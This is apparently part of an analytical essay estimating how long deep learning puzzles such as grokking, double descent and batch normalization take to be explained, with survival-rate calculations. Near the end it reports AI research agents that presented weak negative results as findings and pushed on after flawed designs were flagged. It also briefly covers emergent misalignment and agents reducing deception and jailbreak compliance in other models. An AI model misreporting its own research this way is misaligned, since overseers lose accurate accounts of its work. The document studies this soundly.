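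In such a mixture, a problem's age matters only as evidence of how hard it is, so age adds much less information when a forecaster already knows the problem is hard.

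## Dating deep learning phenomena and their explanations

Surprises in deep learning are harder to date than mathematical conjectures, because researchers may see the same behaviour several times before someone names it, and they often disagree about whether anyone has explained it. A fair record therefore needs rules for what counts as a puzzle or an explanation.

### An inclusion rule and three end points

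*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes deep learning phenomena as surprising observations that conflict with what researchers expected of neural networks. Similarly, a behaviour qualifies here if it surprised researchers and other groups can reproduce it, whether or not anyone has explained it. This rule includes unexplained phenomena, which Schindler's list mostly lacks.

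The wait can end at any of three points:

- **First mechanism:** someone publishes a reason for the behaviour, right or wrong.
- **First tested account:** someone proposes a cause, experimenters change that cause or check one of its consequences, and the result agrees with the proposal.
- **Predictive theory:** a theory correctly gives, in advance, when the behaviour will appear and how strong it will be in networks and data that its creators did not use to build it.

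The first tested explanation is probably the best endpoint for an explanation lag, although an explanation can pass one test and fail the next. The first proposed mechanism can come too early, because it may be wrong. Requiring a predictive theory would set a stricter standard than most historians would apply to physics.

### Nine phenomena

Nine well-known behaviours fit the rule:

- **Adversarial examples** are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to give a wrong answer.
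- **Batch normalization** rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes training faster and more stable.
- **Double descent**, mentioned earlier, is the fall, rise and second fall in a growing model's errors on new data.
- **Grokking** occurs when a network that has memorised its training examples begins, after much more training, to answer new ones correctly.
- The **edge of stability** is a limit beyond which training should break down, and many networks train successfully right beside it.
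- **Neural scaling laws** are regular curves along which a network's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows.
- **In-context learning** is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.
- **Lottery tickets** are small parts of an untrained network that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone.
- **Emergent misalignment** occurs when training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

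The table dates each one by first publication, including preprints. The entries are judgements, and the histories below give the reasons for them.

| Phenomenon | First report | First mechanism | First tested account | Predictive theory in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | 2013 | 2014 or 2019 | None established |
| Benefit of batch normalization | 2015 | 2015 | 2018 | None established |
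| Neural scaling laws | 2017 | 2020 | 2020, in small networks | None established |
| Double descent in neural networks | 2018 | 2018 | 2020 | Only for simpler models |
| Lottery tickets | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | None established |
| In-context learning | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | None established |
| Edge of stability | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | Partial, since 2025 |
| Grokking | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | None established |
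| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | None established |

The median lag to a first mechanism is zero years. The median lag to a first tested account is one year, or two if the later date for adversarial examples is correct. Only one of the nine phenomena has a predictive theory, and that theory is partial. The other eight have gone without one for between one and 13 years. Depending on what counts as an explanation, someone could use this table to argue that researchers explain surprises in deep learning almost immediately or that they have explained hardly any.

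### Six shorter histories

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013 and suggested that they lie in rare pockets of possible inputs that ordinary testing misses. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that a network adds up thousands of inputs, so tiny changes to each in the right direction can add up to a large change. The table lists 2014 because they used this idea to produce adversarial examples in a single step.

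Andrew Ilyas and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2019. They altered images to fool one network, labelled them with that network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images fairly well, so the alterations must have contained patterns useful for real classification. The explanation they tested can be dated to 2014 or 2019, depending on how much one thinks it has to explain.

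The edge of stability has the most complete explanation of the nine. Training reduces a network's **loss**, a measure of its error, by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom and a is the curvature. A training step of size η then changes x to

(1 − ηa) × x

When gradient descent with step size η minimizes ax²/2, each step overshoots by more than the last if the curvature a is greater than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 25 would turn x into −1.5x, then 2.25x. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the curvature in real networks rises to about 2/η and then stays there while the loss keeps falling.

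According to Simon and colleagues, a 2022 account by Alex Damian and others shows why training does not break down. The growing oscillations push the weights back towards regions of lower curvature. Work in 2025 extended this into equations that closely track the training of realistic networks under several training methods. But these equations apply when every step uses the whole data set, whereas engineers normally use small random batches. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks. The start date is also debatable, because Simon and colleagues mention an earlier sign of the behaviour from 2018. Counting from then would lengthen the lag to a tested account from one year to four.

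Scaling laws are the opposite case, with very precise observations but no agreed cause. The loss falls as a power law, so if the exponent for network size were 0.08, for example, a network ten times as large would have about 17% less loss. A theory from 2020 derived the exponent from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and its predictions held in small networks where researchers could set that number themselves. Other theories attribute the exponent to how networks pack many features together or to power laws in the task itself. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law. They consider predicting exponents in advance the decisive test, but no theory can yet do that reliably in realistic settings.

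In-context learning attracted wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. By the end of 2021, researchers had proposed that models infer which task they are facing, and had found **induction heads**, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed small models so that induction heads could form more easily, and in-context learning improved earlier in training. This is good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, but copying a pattern is much simpler than many of the tasks large models learn from a prompt.

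Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, returned the rest to their starting values, and trained the smaller network again. They attributed the smaller network's success to lucky starting values. Experiments in 2019 suggested that the signs of those values mattered more than their sizes. Jeffares and van der Schaar think later evidence strongly supports the claim that such networks exist, but their existence doesn't by itself explain why they work.

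Researchers reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. A few months later, a group at OpenAI found directions in a model's internal activity that resembled a misbehaving character. Strengthening these directions produced misaligned answers and weakening them reduced such answers, so this explanation passed a test within the year. It does not provide a general way to predict which training data will cause the problem.

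### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as parameters are added, because a model with too few misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise in its training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin et al., 2018) reported that the error can fall again once a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. The paper named this pattern "double descent" and showed it in neural networks and several other kinds of model.

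*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces double descent to 1989, when F. Vallet and colleagues found it in simple linear classifiers trained on artificial data. They varied the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters, but the peak in test error depends on the ratio between the two. Manfred Opper and colleagues published a first theoretical result in 1990. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that looked much like the ones Belkin's group published in 2018.

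Loog and colleagues reject the idea that researchers had overlooked the pattern. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) also notes that researchers returned to the peak many times after 1989. A small group in physics and pattern recognition evidently knew about it, but most people working on deep learning did not. The recognition lag in deep learning was therefore about 29 years, even though theorists had started explaining the peak within a year.

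The linear case shows why a peak occurs. Suppose a model has p weights and n training examples. If p equals n, there is usually exactly one way to fit every example, including its errors, and that fit may need enormous weights that make predictions on new data erratic. If p is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest weights. In the simplest version, with large n and unrelated inputs of equal variance, errors in the training data add this much to the average squared error on new data:

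σ² × p / (n − p) when p is less than n

σ² × n / (p − n) when p is greater than n

σ² is the variance of the errors in the training data. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the extra error is 1 at 50 weights, 9 at 90 weights and 10 at 110 weights. It falls back to 1 at 200 weights and to about 0.1 at 1,000. These formulas leave out the part of the total error that comes from real patterns the model misses.

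Skurichina and Duin had already reported in 1998 that adding random features, which contain no information, could improve a classifier at the error peak, where p = n. This is expected if moving away from p = n in either direction reduces the error.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, calls this kind of linear regression one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent, but notes that deep networks also learn features, which the formula doesn't capture. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reported that several regression models had been solved exactly, but that there was still no explanation of why the curve should occur. Its experiments separated the error into **bias**, the part that remains after averaging over many training sets, and **variance**, the part that changes from one training set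 to another. As networks grew, bias fell, while variance rose and then fell. In most experiments bias was larger than variance, so the total error only declined. When the researchers added wrong labels to the training data, which increases variance, the second descent appeared. The 2020 date in the table refers to this test.

The early reports may have concerned a different phenomenon. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) examines whether the peak in linear models and the peak in nonlinear networks are the same, and describes error curves that contain both. If they are different, the 1989 date applies only to the peak in linear models.

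| End point | Lag from 1989 | Lag from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First theoretical result for linear classifiers, 1990 | 1 year | – |
| Random features reduce the error at the peak, 1998 | 9 years | – |
| Small-weights mechanism for modern models, 2018 | 29 years | 0 years |
| Exact solutions for some regression models, 2019 | 30 years | 1 year |
| Variance account tested in deep networks, 2020 | 31 years | 2 years |
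| Predictive theory for deep networks | At least 37 years | At least 8 years |

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, question whether the pattern conflicts with classical statistics. They repeated Belkin's experiments with decision trees, which make predictions by sorting examples into groups called leaves. The number of parameters first grew because a single tree gained more leaves, and then, once the tree could grow no further, because the model averaged more trees. Adding only leaves or only trees gave an ordinary error curve with at most one descent and one rise. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak.

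Curth and colleagues found something similar in linear regression. Beyond n parameters, the model still fits only n independent quantities, but the extra parameters improve the patterns it builds them from. When they plotted the error against an effective number of parameters, the double descent became a U-shaped curve again. This is a good reason to think that, for these models, the puzzle came from what was plotted on the horizontal axis. But this analysis didn't include deep networks, so it can't settle the case in the table.

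Belkin told MIT Technology Review, in *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, that the theory had seemed to explain the basics until people built models that could speak 100 languages. After that, he said, "we understand nothing at all". Researchers are still proposing explanations of double descent, including *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026).

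### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. A network usually trains on a small batch of examples at a time. For each signal x inside the network, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation s over the batch, then replaces x with

γ × (x − μ) / s + β

where γ and β are two numbers that the network learns. Ioffe and Szegedy designed this to reduce what they called **internal covariate shift**. Each layer of a network takes its inputs from the layer before it, so whenever the earlier layer changes during training, the later one has to adapt to different inputs. Keeping the mean and spread of those inputs steady should make its task easier.

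Batch normalization was introduced together with an explanation of why it works, so the lag to the first end point is zero. The explanation was widely accepted. When the method already had more than 6,000 citations, *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) reported that there was little concrete evidence for the explanation and tested it directly.

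They trained three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization step. The mean and spread of the noise kept changing, which made the inputs to later layers even less stable than in the first network. If batch normalization worked by stabilizing these inputs, the noise should have removed its benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the one without normalization. The same amount of noise stopped the network without normalization from training at all.

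Because the mean and spread of the inputs may be a poor measure of the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the best direction for adjusting a layer changes when the earlier layers are updated. Batch normalization often made this shift larger. A 25-layer network with no nonlinear steps trained much better with normalization, even though its shift rose from almost none to a great deal.

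Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss landscape smoother. On a smooth landscape, the slope changes little over a short distance, so training can take larger steps. They found that the change in slope along the direction of each step differed nearly a hundredfold between networks with and without batch normalization. Other ways of normalizing the signals also smoothed the landscape and improved training, even though the distribution of inputs shifted more than it did without normalization.

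The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment showed that training can go well without stable inputs, but no experiment in the study removed the smoothness while keeping batch normalization, so smoothness could cause better training or only accompany it. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents a proof of the smoothing effect that holds only in certain situations.

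There are also rival accounts. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to separating the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work on residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. According to that work, batch normalization makes these networks rely at first on their shorter paths, which are easier to train. These accounts may describe different parts of one effect, but even then there would be no agreed date for the end of the lag.

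Counting from 2015, when batch normalization was introduced, the lag is zero years to the first proposed mechanism, three years to the first account that passed a test, and at least 11 years to a predictive theory. The starting date is also uncertain. Ioffe and Szegedy expected the method to help, so its success was not much of a surprise, and it became a puzzle only in 2018, when the accepted explanation failed. Counting from then, the smoothness account has a lag of zero, because it was proposed in the same paper that showed this failure.

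A historian compiling this table in 2017 would have recorded batch normalization as explained in the year it appeared, and most of the field would have agreed. Several other short lags in the table are for explanations that researchers have had only a few years to disprove.

### Grokking

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. They were training networks to add numbers, and the networks memorised the examples without learning to solve new ones. Then the researchers left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found that the networks had learned to add. Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (January 2022) that networks could go from chance-level to perfect performance on new examples long after they had fitted their training data. Networks with fewer training examples needed more training to do this.

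In May 2022, Ziming Liu and others proposed a first mechanism, based on how networks learn to represent numbers. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed a more general one in October, based on how the loss varies with the overall size of a network's weights. On the training examples, the curve looks like an L, because any network with large enough weights can fit them. On new examples, it looks like a U, because the loss is low only when the weights are of moderate size. A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits its training data quickly, but improves on new data only once its weights have shrunk to a moderate size.

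Many training methods shrink the weights slightly at every step. If they shrink by a fraction r each time, the number of steps needed to go from a starting size w₀ to a good size w₁ is about

ln(w₀ / w₁) / r

With r = 0.001, a network that starts at eight times the good size needs about 2,080 steps, and one that starts at twice that size needs about 690. Halving r doubles both delays. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in networks trained on arithmetic. The explanation therefore passed a serious test within nine months, since experimenters could use it to switch grokking on and off.

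Neel Nanda and colleagues explained one case in far more detail in January 2023. They studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This works like a clock: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. On a clock face, nine is an angle of 270° and five is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or two o'clock. The network had learned to turn each number into angles and combine them with the rule

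cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Nanda's group checked this by removing parts of the network's activity. Performance collapsed without the components that represented these angles, but removing the others did no harm. They also found that the network built up this method gradually, well before its answers to new sums suddenly improved. That improvement came as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

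This explained what one kind of network learns and why its progress looks sudden, but it could not explain grokking in general, because few tasks resemble clock arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. They suggested that grokking may be possible in any model whose training balances errors against complexity. Any account of grokking that depends on the internal circuits of neural networks is therefore incomplete.

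In 2024 Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think there was a consensus about what was going on in grokking. Explanations have kept appearing since. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites papers that connect grokking with compression, with numerical instability and with a transition borrowed from quantum physics.

The first mechanism for grokking came four months after the phenomenon was reported, a test across several kinds of data came after nine months, and a detailed explanation of an arithmetic network came after 12 months. There is still no general theory after almost five years. A researcher who cared only about modular addition could reasonably say the puzzle was solved in 2023.

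### Whether these puzzles matter

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that many of these phenomena deserve explanations of their own. They discuss double descent, grokking and lottery tickets, whose original papers had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025. They found that 389 papers at the three main machine learning conferences of 2024 mentioned at least one of these phenomena. But they see little evidence that any of the three phenomena matters much to people who build real systems.

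Double descent usually disappears when engineers use standard precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early. It generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Grokking occurs mainly in small arithmetic data sets and weakens as the data set grows. Liu and colleagues produced it elsewhere, but only by starting with unusually large weights. The known way to find a lottery ticket is to train the full network first, so it doesn't save the computation that training only a smaller network would.

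The case of grokking is disputed. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* describes experiments by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues on standard image data sets and a language model. They saw no grokking with ordinary test images, but performance on adversarial examples improved late in training. This is a useful finding about real data, but it concerns resistance to adversarial changes, whereas Power and colleagues studied the ability to handle new examples. The result is therefore compatible with Jeffares and van der Schaar's view that the original form of grokking is rare in practice.

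They also complain that researchers explain each puzzle separately, with a hypothesis made to fit it. To show how easy this is, they counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters and found that the count tracked both double descent and grokking. Prime numbers are not a credible cause of either one. But the prime-number explanation would count as a first mechanism if they had proposed it seriously, which is a good reason to distrust the column of zeros in the table. It probably wouldn't count as a tested account, because adding prime numbers to a network is unlikely to improve the network.

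Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in studying such puzzles. An edge case can test a general theory, which should explain unusual training as well as ordinary training. Double descent led researchers to re-examine the bias-variance trade-off, which guides decisions about model size. Work on grokking exposed a numerical weakness in a standard component of neural networks and led to a more stable replacement. The finding that linear regression can grok is also useful, because it rules out a whole class of explanations with little effort.

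This reply is persuasive and favours the third end point. If edge cases are valuable as tests of general theories, an explanation that applies only to the edge case lacks most of that value. A critic might answer that curiosity is reason enough to solve a puzzle. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that curiosity motivates some research, but point out that most people in this field want their work to be useful eventually.

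Their objection makes little difference to the dates. Excluding the three phenomena they discuss raises the median lag to a first tested account from one year to 1.5 years, and the remaining six still lack a full predictive theory. The choice of which phenomena to include does matter when deciding which puzzles resemble the ones that affect safety, since emergent misalignment and adversarial examples are much more relevant there than lottery tickets.

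### Biases in the table

All nine phenomena are famous, so the table probably has the same opposing biases as the lists of conjectures. Surprises explained within a week rarely get a name or a workshop, and researchers may have stopped discussing others that they failed to understand. There is no count of either group.

The record is also very short. Apart from the early work on double descent, nothing in the table began before 2013, so no other wait can exceed 13 years. A similar table for physics made in 1924, 13 years after the discovery of superconductivity, would have listed it as open, and the explanation took another 33 years. The open cases need the methods described earlier for unfinished waits, but no method can provide evidence about waits longer than the record covers.

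The nine cases are not independent either. Langosco and colleagues have argued that grokking and double descent are aspects of the same phenomenon. If they are right, one theory could explain both, and the table contains fewer than nine separate puzzles.

The most serious problem is that nobody in deep learning has the authority to decide when an explanation has succeeded. Mathematicians can check a proof, and Schindler could rely on a Nobel committee's judgement that a discovery was sound. Deep learning researchers who propose an explanation usually choose and run the first test themselves. Dating each explanation from its first success therefore tends to give early dates.

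The table would be better if several researchers dated the same phenomena separately, using written criteria for each end point. The dates need checking most, because choosing a different but reasonable tested account for adversarial examples would raise their lag from one year to six and double the table's median lag.

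## What a base rate for deep learning would look like

The nine dated phenomena are enough to attempt a base rate for explanations in deep learning. This takes six steps: define the event, choose the reference classes, keep the cases that are still unexplained, estimate a survival curve, adjust for known differences between the past and the future, and report a range. The definition matters most, because the chance of an explanation within a year is about 47% on one reasonable definition and less than 2% on another.

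### The event and the candidate classes

The wait starts when a behaviour is first reported. It can end when an explanation passes a test (a tested account), or only when a theory predicts the behaviour in new networks (a predictive theory). A forecaster should choose between these end points before looking at the lags, because choosing afterwards can produce almost any answer. The first proposed mechanism comes too early to be a useful end point.

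The table compares the records that could supply past cases.

| Reference class | Interval measured | Unresolved cases | Value for this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping beauties | Publication to heavy citation | Mixed with papers nobody will ever need | Wrong interval |
| Nobel Prize lags | Discovery to award | Missing | Wrong interval |
| Observation-first physics | Observation to an at least partly correct explanation | Almost all missing | Right interval, probably too short |
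| Mathematical conjectures | Statement to proof or disproof | Included | A different task, but a useful slow comparison |
| Deep learning phenomena | First report to a tested account or a predictive theory | Included, though forgotten puzzles are missing | Closest in subject, but small and recent |

Sleeping beauties and prize lags can be set aside, because neither would change much if scientists suddenly became twice as good at explaining things.

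Schindler's physics cases cover nearly the right interval. His end point falls between the two end points for deep learning, because he knows which explanations survived, whereas a tested account from 2022 may still turn out to be wrong. For conjectures, the interval ends with a proof. Proving a conjecture differs from explaining an observation, but it is at least as demanding as developing a predictive theory.

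### What the nine phenomena imply

With the earlier date for adversarial examples, the nine waits for a tested account add up to about 14 years. This counts grokking as nine months and assumes four months for emergent misalignment, instead of entering both as zero. All nine waits ended, so the constant-rate estimate is 9/14, or about 0.64 a year, and the average wait is 1.6 years. The chance of a tested account within t years is

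1 − e^(−0.64t)

Of the nine phenomena, only the edge of stability has a predictive theory, which is partial and took four years. The waits for all nine add up to 64 years, so the rate is one theory per 64 years of waiting, or 1.6% a year, which implies an average wait of 64 years.

The Kaplan-Meier curve for predictive theories drops only once. Eight phenomena were under observation four years after their first report, and one of them got a predictive theory at that point. The estimated share still without one therefore falls to 7/8, or 88%, and stays there until the record ends at year 13. The curve never reaches 50%, so it gives no median wait. The constant-rate estimate is similar, with 86% still open after ten years, but this agreement is expected because both methods rely on the same single success.

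The table gives the chance of an explanation under each end point, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| End point | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested account | 47% (25–70%) | 96% (77% to over 99%) | Over 99% (95% to almost 100%) |
| Predictive theory, counting the partial one | 1.6% (0.04–8%) | 7.5% (0.2–35%) | 14% (0.4–58%) |
| Predictive theory, not counting it | At most 4.5% | At most 21% | At most 37% |

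The last row has only upper limits because there were no successes in 65 years of waiting. That gives an estimated rate of zero, but the true rate could be higher. At 4.6% a year, the chance of seeing no success in that time would be e^(−0.046 × 65), or 5%, so rates above that are hard to reconcile with the record.

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the data. Using the later date for adversarial examples lowers the one-year chance of a tested account from 47% to 38%. Missing cases could lower it further. If the table omits three forgotten puzzles from 2018 that still have no tested account, including them would add 24 years of waiting and no successes. The chance of a tested account would then fall to 21% within one year, 69% within five and 91% within ten.

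The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. In Schindler's physics cases, physicists explained about half of the surprises within a year, whereas a constant rate with the same mean wait would predict 7%. The nine slow cases then took 27 years on average. Deep learning's record gives a similar chance of a tested account within the first year, but a constant rate implies that a puzzle still open after that has a 92% chance of getting one within the next four years. Nothing in the physics cases supports a chance that high. If deep learning also has a mixture of easy and hard puzzles, the five-year and ten-year figures for tested accounts are too high, and the record is too short to show it yet.

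### Are neural networks easier to explain?

Simon and colleagues think deep learning should be unusually open to scientific explanation. Engineers know a network's architecture, its training data, the loss it minimises and the rule that updates its weights. They can also record every weight and internal signal throughout training, then repeat the experiment with one thing changed. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds the research, Simon contrasts this with theoretical neuroscience, where people can write down any model they like but measure very little of the brain.

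On this view, everything about the learning process can be observed, and the obstacle to explaining it is complexity. The weights interact nonlinearly, training depends subtly on the settings engineers choose, and nobody has found a simple description of natural images or text. Simon and colleagues expect to find regularities despite this complexity, just as a gas behaves regularly even though nobody can track its individual molecules. They expect a theory, which they call **learning mechanics**, that would describe training quantitatively, mostly through averages and other summary measures.

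They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly and learn about others by imagining networks of infinite width or depth. Some properties of real networks follow simple laws, such as scaling laws. Theorists have worked out the separate effects of some training settings that engineers used to adjust by trial and error. Finally, different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

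The fourth kind includes the theory's clearest practical success. Engineers can't afford to test many learning rates, or step sizes, on a very large network, so they would like to find the best one on a small network and reuse it. With the usual settings this fails, because the best learning rate falls as networks get wider. Greg Yang and colleagues studied how each setting must change with width if very wide networks are to keep learning new features of their data. The learning rate takes the form

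η = η₀ × width^c

The exponent c comes from theory, and engineers find η₀ on a small network. If c were −1, a network ten times as wide would need one-tenth the learning rate. The method is called **maximal update parameterization**, or µP. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that its theory concerns the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain how well it works at ordinary widths.

How much µP shows is disputed. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts its writer's sceptical review of the learning mechanics paper. The writer had seen µP as one brilliant person's isolated achievement, but then traced it to earlier studies of how signals pass through untrained networks. That makes it the product of a tradition whose predictions have held up in practice. But the essay still calls a strong theory "far from established". Such a theory would explain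 why large networks do well on new data, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn.

The other evidence has gaps too. Of the two main kinds of solvable network, deep linear networks have realistic training dynamics but can represent only straight-line relationships, while kernel methods can represent curved ones but don't learn new features. No general model yet combines the two. Simon and colleagues also report that networks trained on different tasks seem to form similar internal representations, though they add that this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

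µP is missing from the nine phenomena because it solved an engineering problem, and no famous surprise prompted it. Someone could fairly object that this leaves out theory's best result. If µP counted as a second predictive theory after, say, a five-year wait, the rate would rise from 1.6% to 2.9% a year and the ten-year chance from 14% to 25%. This is a real change, though it is well inside the confidence interval.

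Researchers could already measure everything about their networks when they studied the nine phenomena, so the estimated rates include whatever advantage this gives them. Raising the rates for measurability would count that advantage twice. The adjustment makes sense only for a forecaster who starts from rates in physics, where experiments are slower and much harder to repeat.

The record also suggests that complete access to a network has helped researchers test ideas more than it has helped them find a theory that works elsewhere. Easy testing may be why tested accounts arrived so quickly. Nguyen makes a similar distinction in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Because a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, theorists can analyse the network itself instead of an approximate model of it, but it is so complicated that they can seldom predict what it will do.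 They mostly explore first and look for regularities afterwards.

Simon and colleagues point out that the field has grown and attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, which is a better reason to expect faster progress. More people working on the same puzzles should raise the rate above its past average. It is hard to say by how much, because new researchers may also choose new puzzles.

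### Systems that keep changing

Developers replace AI systems every few years, whereas a planet stays the same while astronomers study it. Simon and colleagues themselves write that the mysteries are arguably deeper in the era of large language models than one or two decades ago. A correct explanation of a 2018 image classifier may still leave a regulator in 2026 with the same questions about a language model.

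A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an explanation arrives at a constant rate λ, and the kind of system it concerns becomes obsolete at a constant rate μ. The chance that the explanation comes first is

λ / (λ + μ)

If systems last five years on average, μ is 0.2. A tested account, with λ = 0.64, then has a 76% chance of arriving in time. A predictive theory, with λ = 0.016, has a 7% chance.

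This assumes that an explanation is useless for the next kind of system, which is too pessimistic. Gradient descent has stayed in use through many changes of architecture, so a theory of it would carry over. The similarities between different networks also suggest that some explanations will last. In the Imbue interview, Simon says large-scale training methods have largely converged, which makes the science easier than when they were still changing. The obsolescence rate is probably low for explanations of the training process and higher for explanations of what a particular model has learned, which is often what safety questions are about.

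### Automated research so far

People did almost all the work of explaining the nine phenomena. If AI agents can do a growing share of research, past rates may be a poor guide to the next decade. The evidence from 2026 bears on which parts of the work agents can do.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten undesirable behaviours in another model by training it further. The behaviours included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and complying with prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The agents' methods significantly reduced the behaviours while largely preserving general ability. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

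These agents repaired failures without needing to explain them. The researchers chose the task partly because public benchmarks can measure success, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Explanations have no such score, and a repair can work without a correct one. Engineers used batch normalization for three years while believing an explanation that later failed, and an agent could likewise remove a behaviour without anyone knowing what caused it. Successful repairs may still help theorists, because a good explanation has to account for why those repairs work and others don't.

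Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to explanation. They gave agents the central research questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, further credits for experiments, and the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as a conference submission.

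The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out problems with the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each spent less than half of its budget for model access.

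These are serious weaknesses in a researcher trying to explain a puzzle. A researcher can reject the correct explanation because of a weak experiment, and won't discover the mistake without returning to it. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and got similar results. They plan a larger study with newer models, and their result may not hold for long because the field is moving so quickly.

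AI looks more promising in mathematics, where OpenAI has announced AI-generated proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an agent looking for the cause of grokking has no equivalent way to know that it has finished.

Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory. They expect breakthroughs to come from scientists who use AI or work alongside it, at least for a transitional period. This fits the 2026 evidence that agents were good at engineering and at improving a measurable score but poor at judging what an experiment had shown.

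### The effect of doubling the rate

Suppose automation doubles the rate at which researchers explain puzzles. The share still open after any given time is then the square of what it would have been, because

e^(−2λt) = (e^(−λt))²

| End point and rate | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested account, past rate | 47% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Tested account, doubled rate | 72% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |
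| Predictive theory, past rate | 1.6% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Predictive theory, doubled rate | 3.1% | 14% | 27% |

Doubling the rate would cut the average wait for a predictive theory from 64 years to 32. A given phenomenon would still have only about a one-in-four chance of getting such a theory within ten years. If the doubling began after five years, that chance would be 21%.

Automating the engineering alone might not even double the rate. If engineering takes half the time needed to reach an explanation and agents reduce that to nothing, the work goes twice as fast. If it takes a quarter, the work goes only a third faster. Faster experiments could also let researchers test ideas they would never have had time for. Much larger increases are possible if agents learn to do the rest of the work, and we can't use the past record to rule that out or predict when it might happen.

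### A range for a new phenomenon

The classes and adjustments can be combined into rough ranges for a newly reported phenomenon.

| End point | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested account | 20–70% | 50–99% | 55–99% |
| Predictive theory | 0.6–8% | 3–35% | 6–58% |

For tested accounts, the low one-year figure assumes three forgotten failures. The low figures for five and ten years come from Schindler's physics cases, of which at least about half were explained within a year and a little over half within ten. For predictive theories, the low figures use Bergal's estimate of the rate at which mathematicians solve conjectures. The high figures come from the confidence intervals for the nine phenomena and allow for a doubling of the central estimate.

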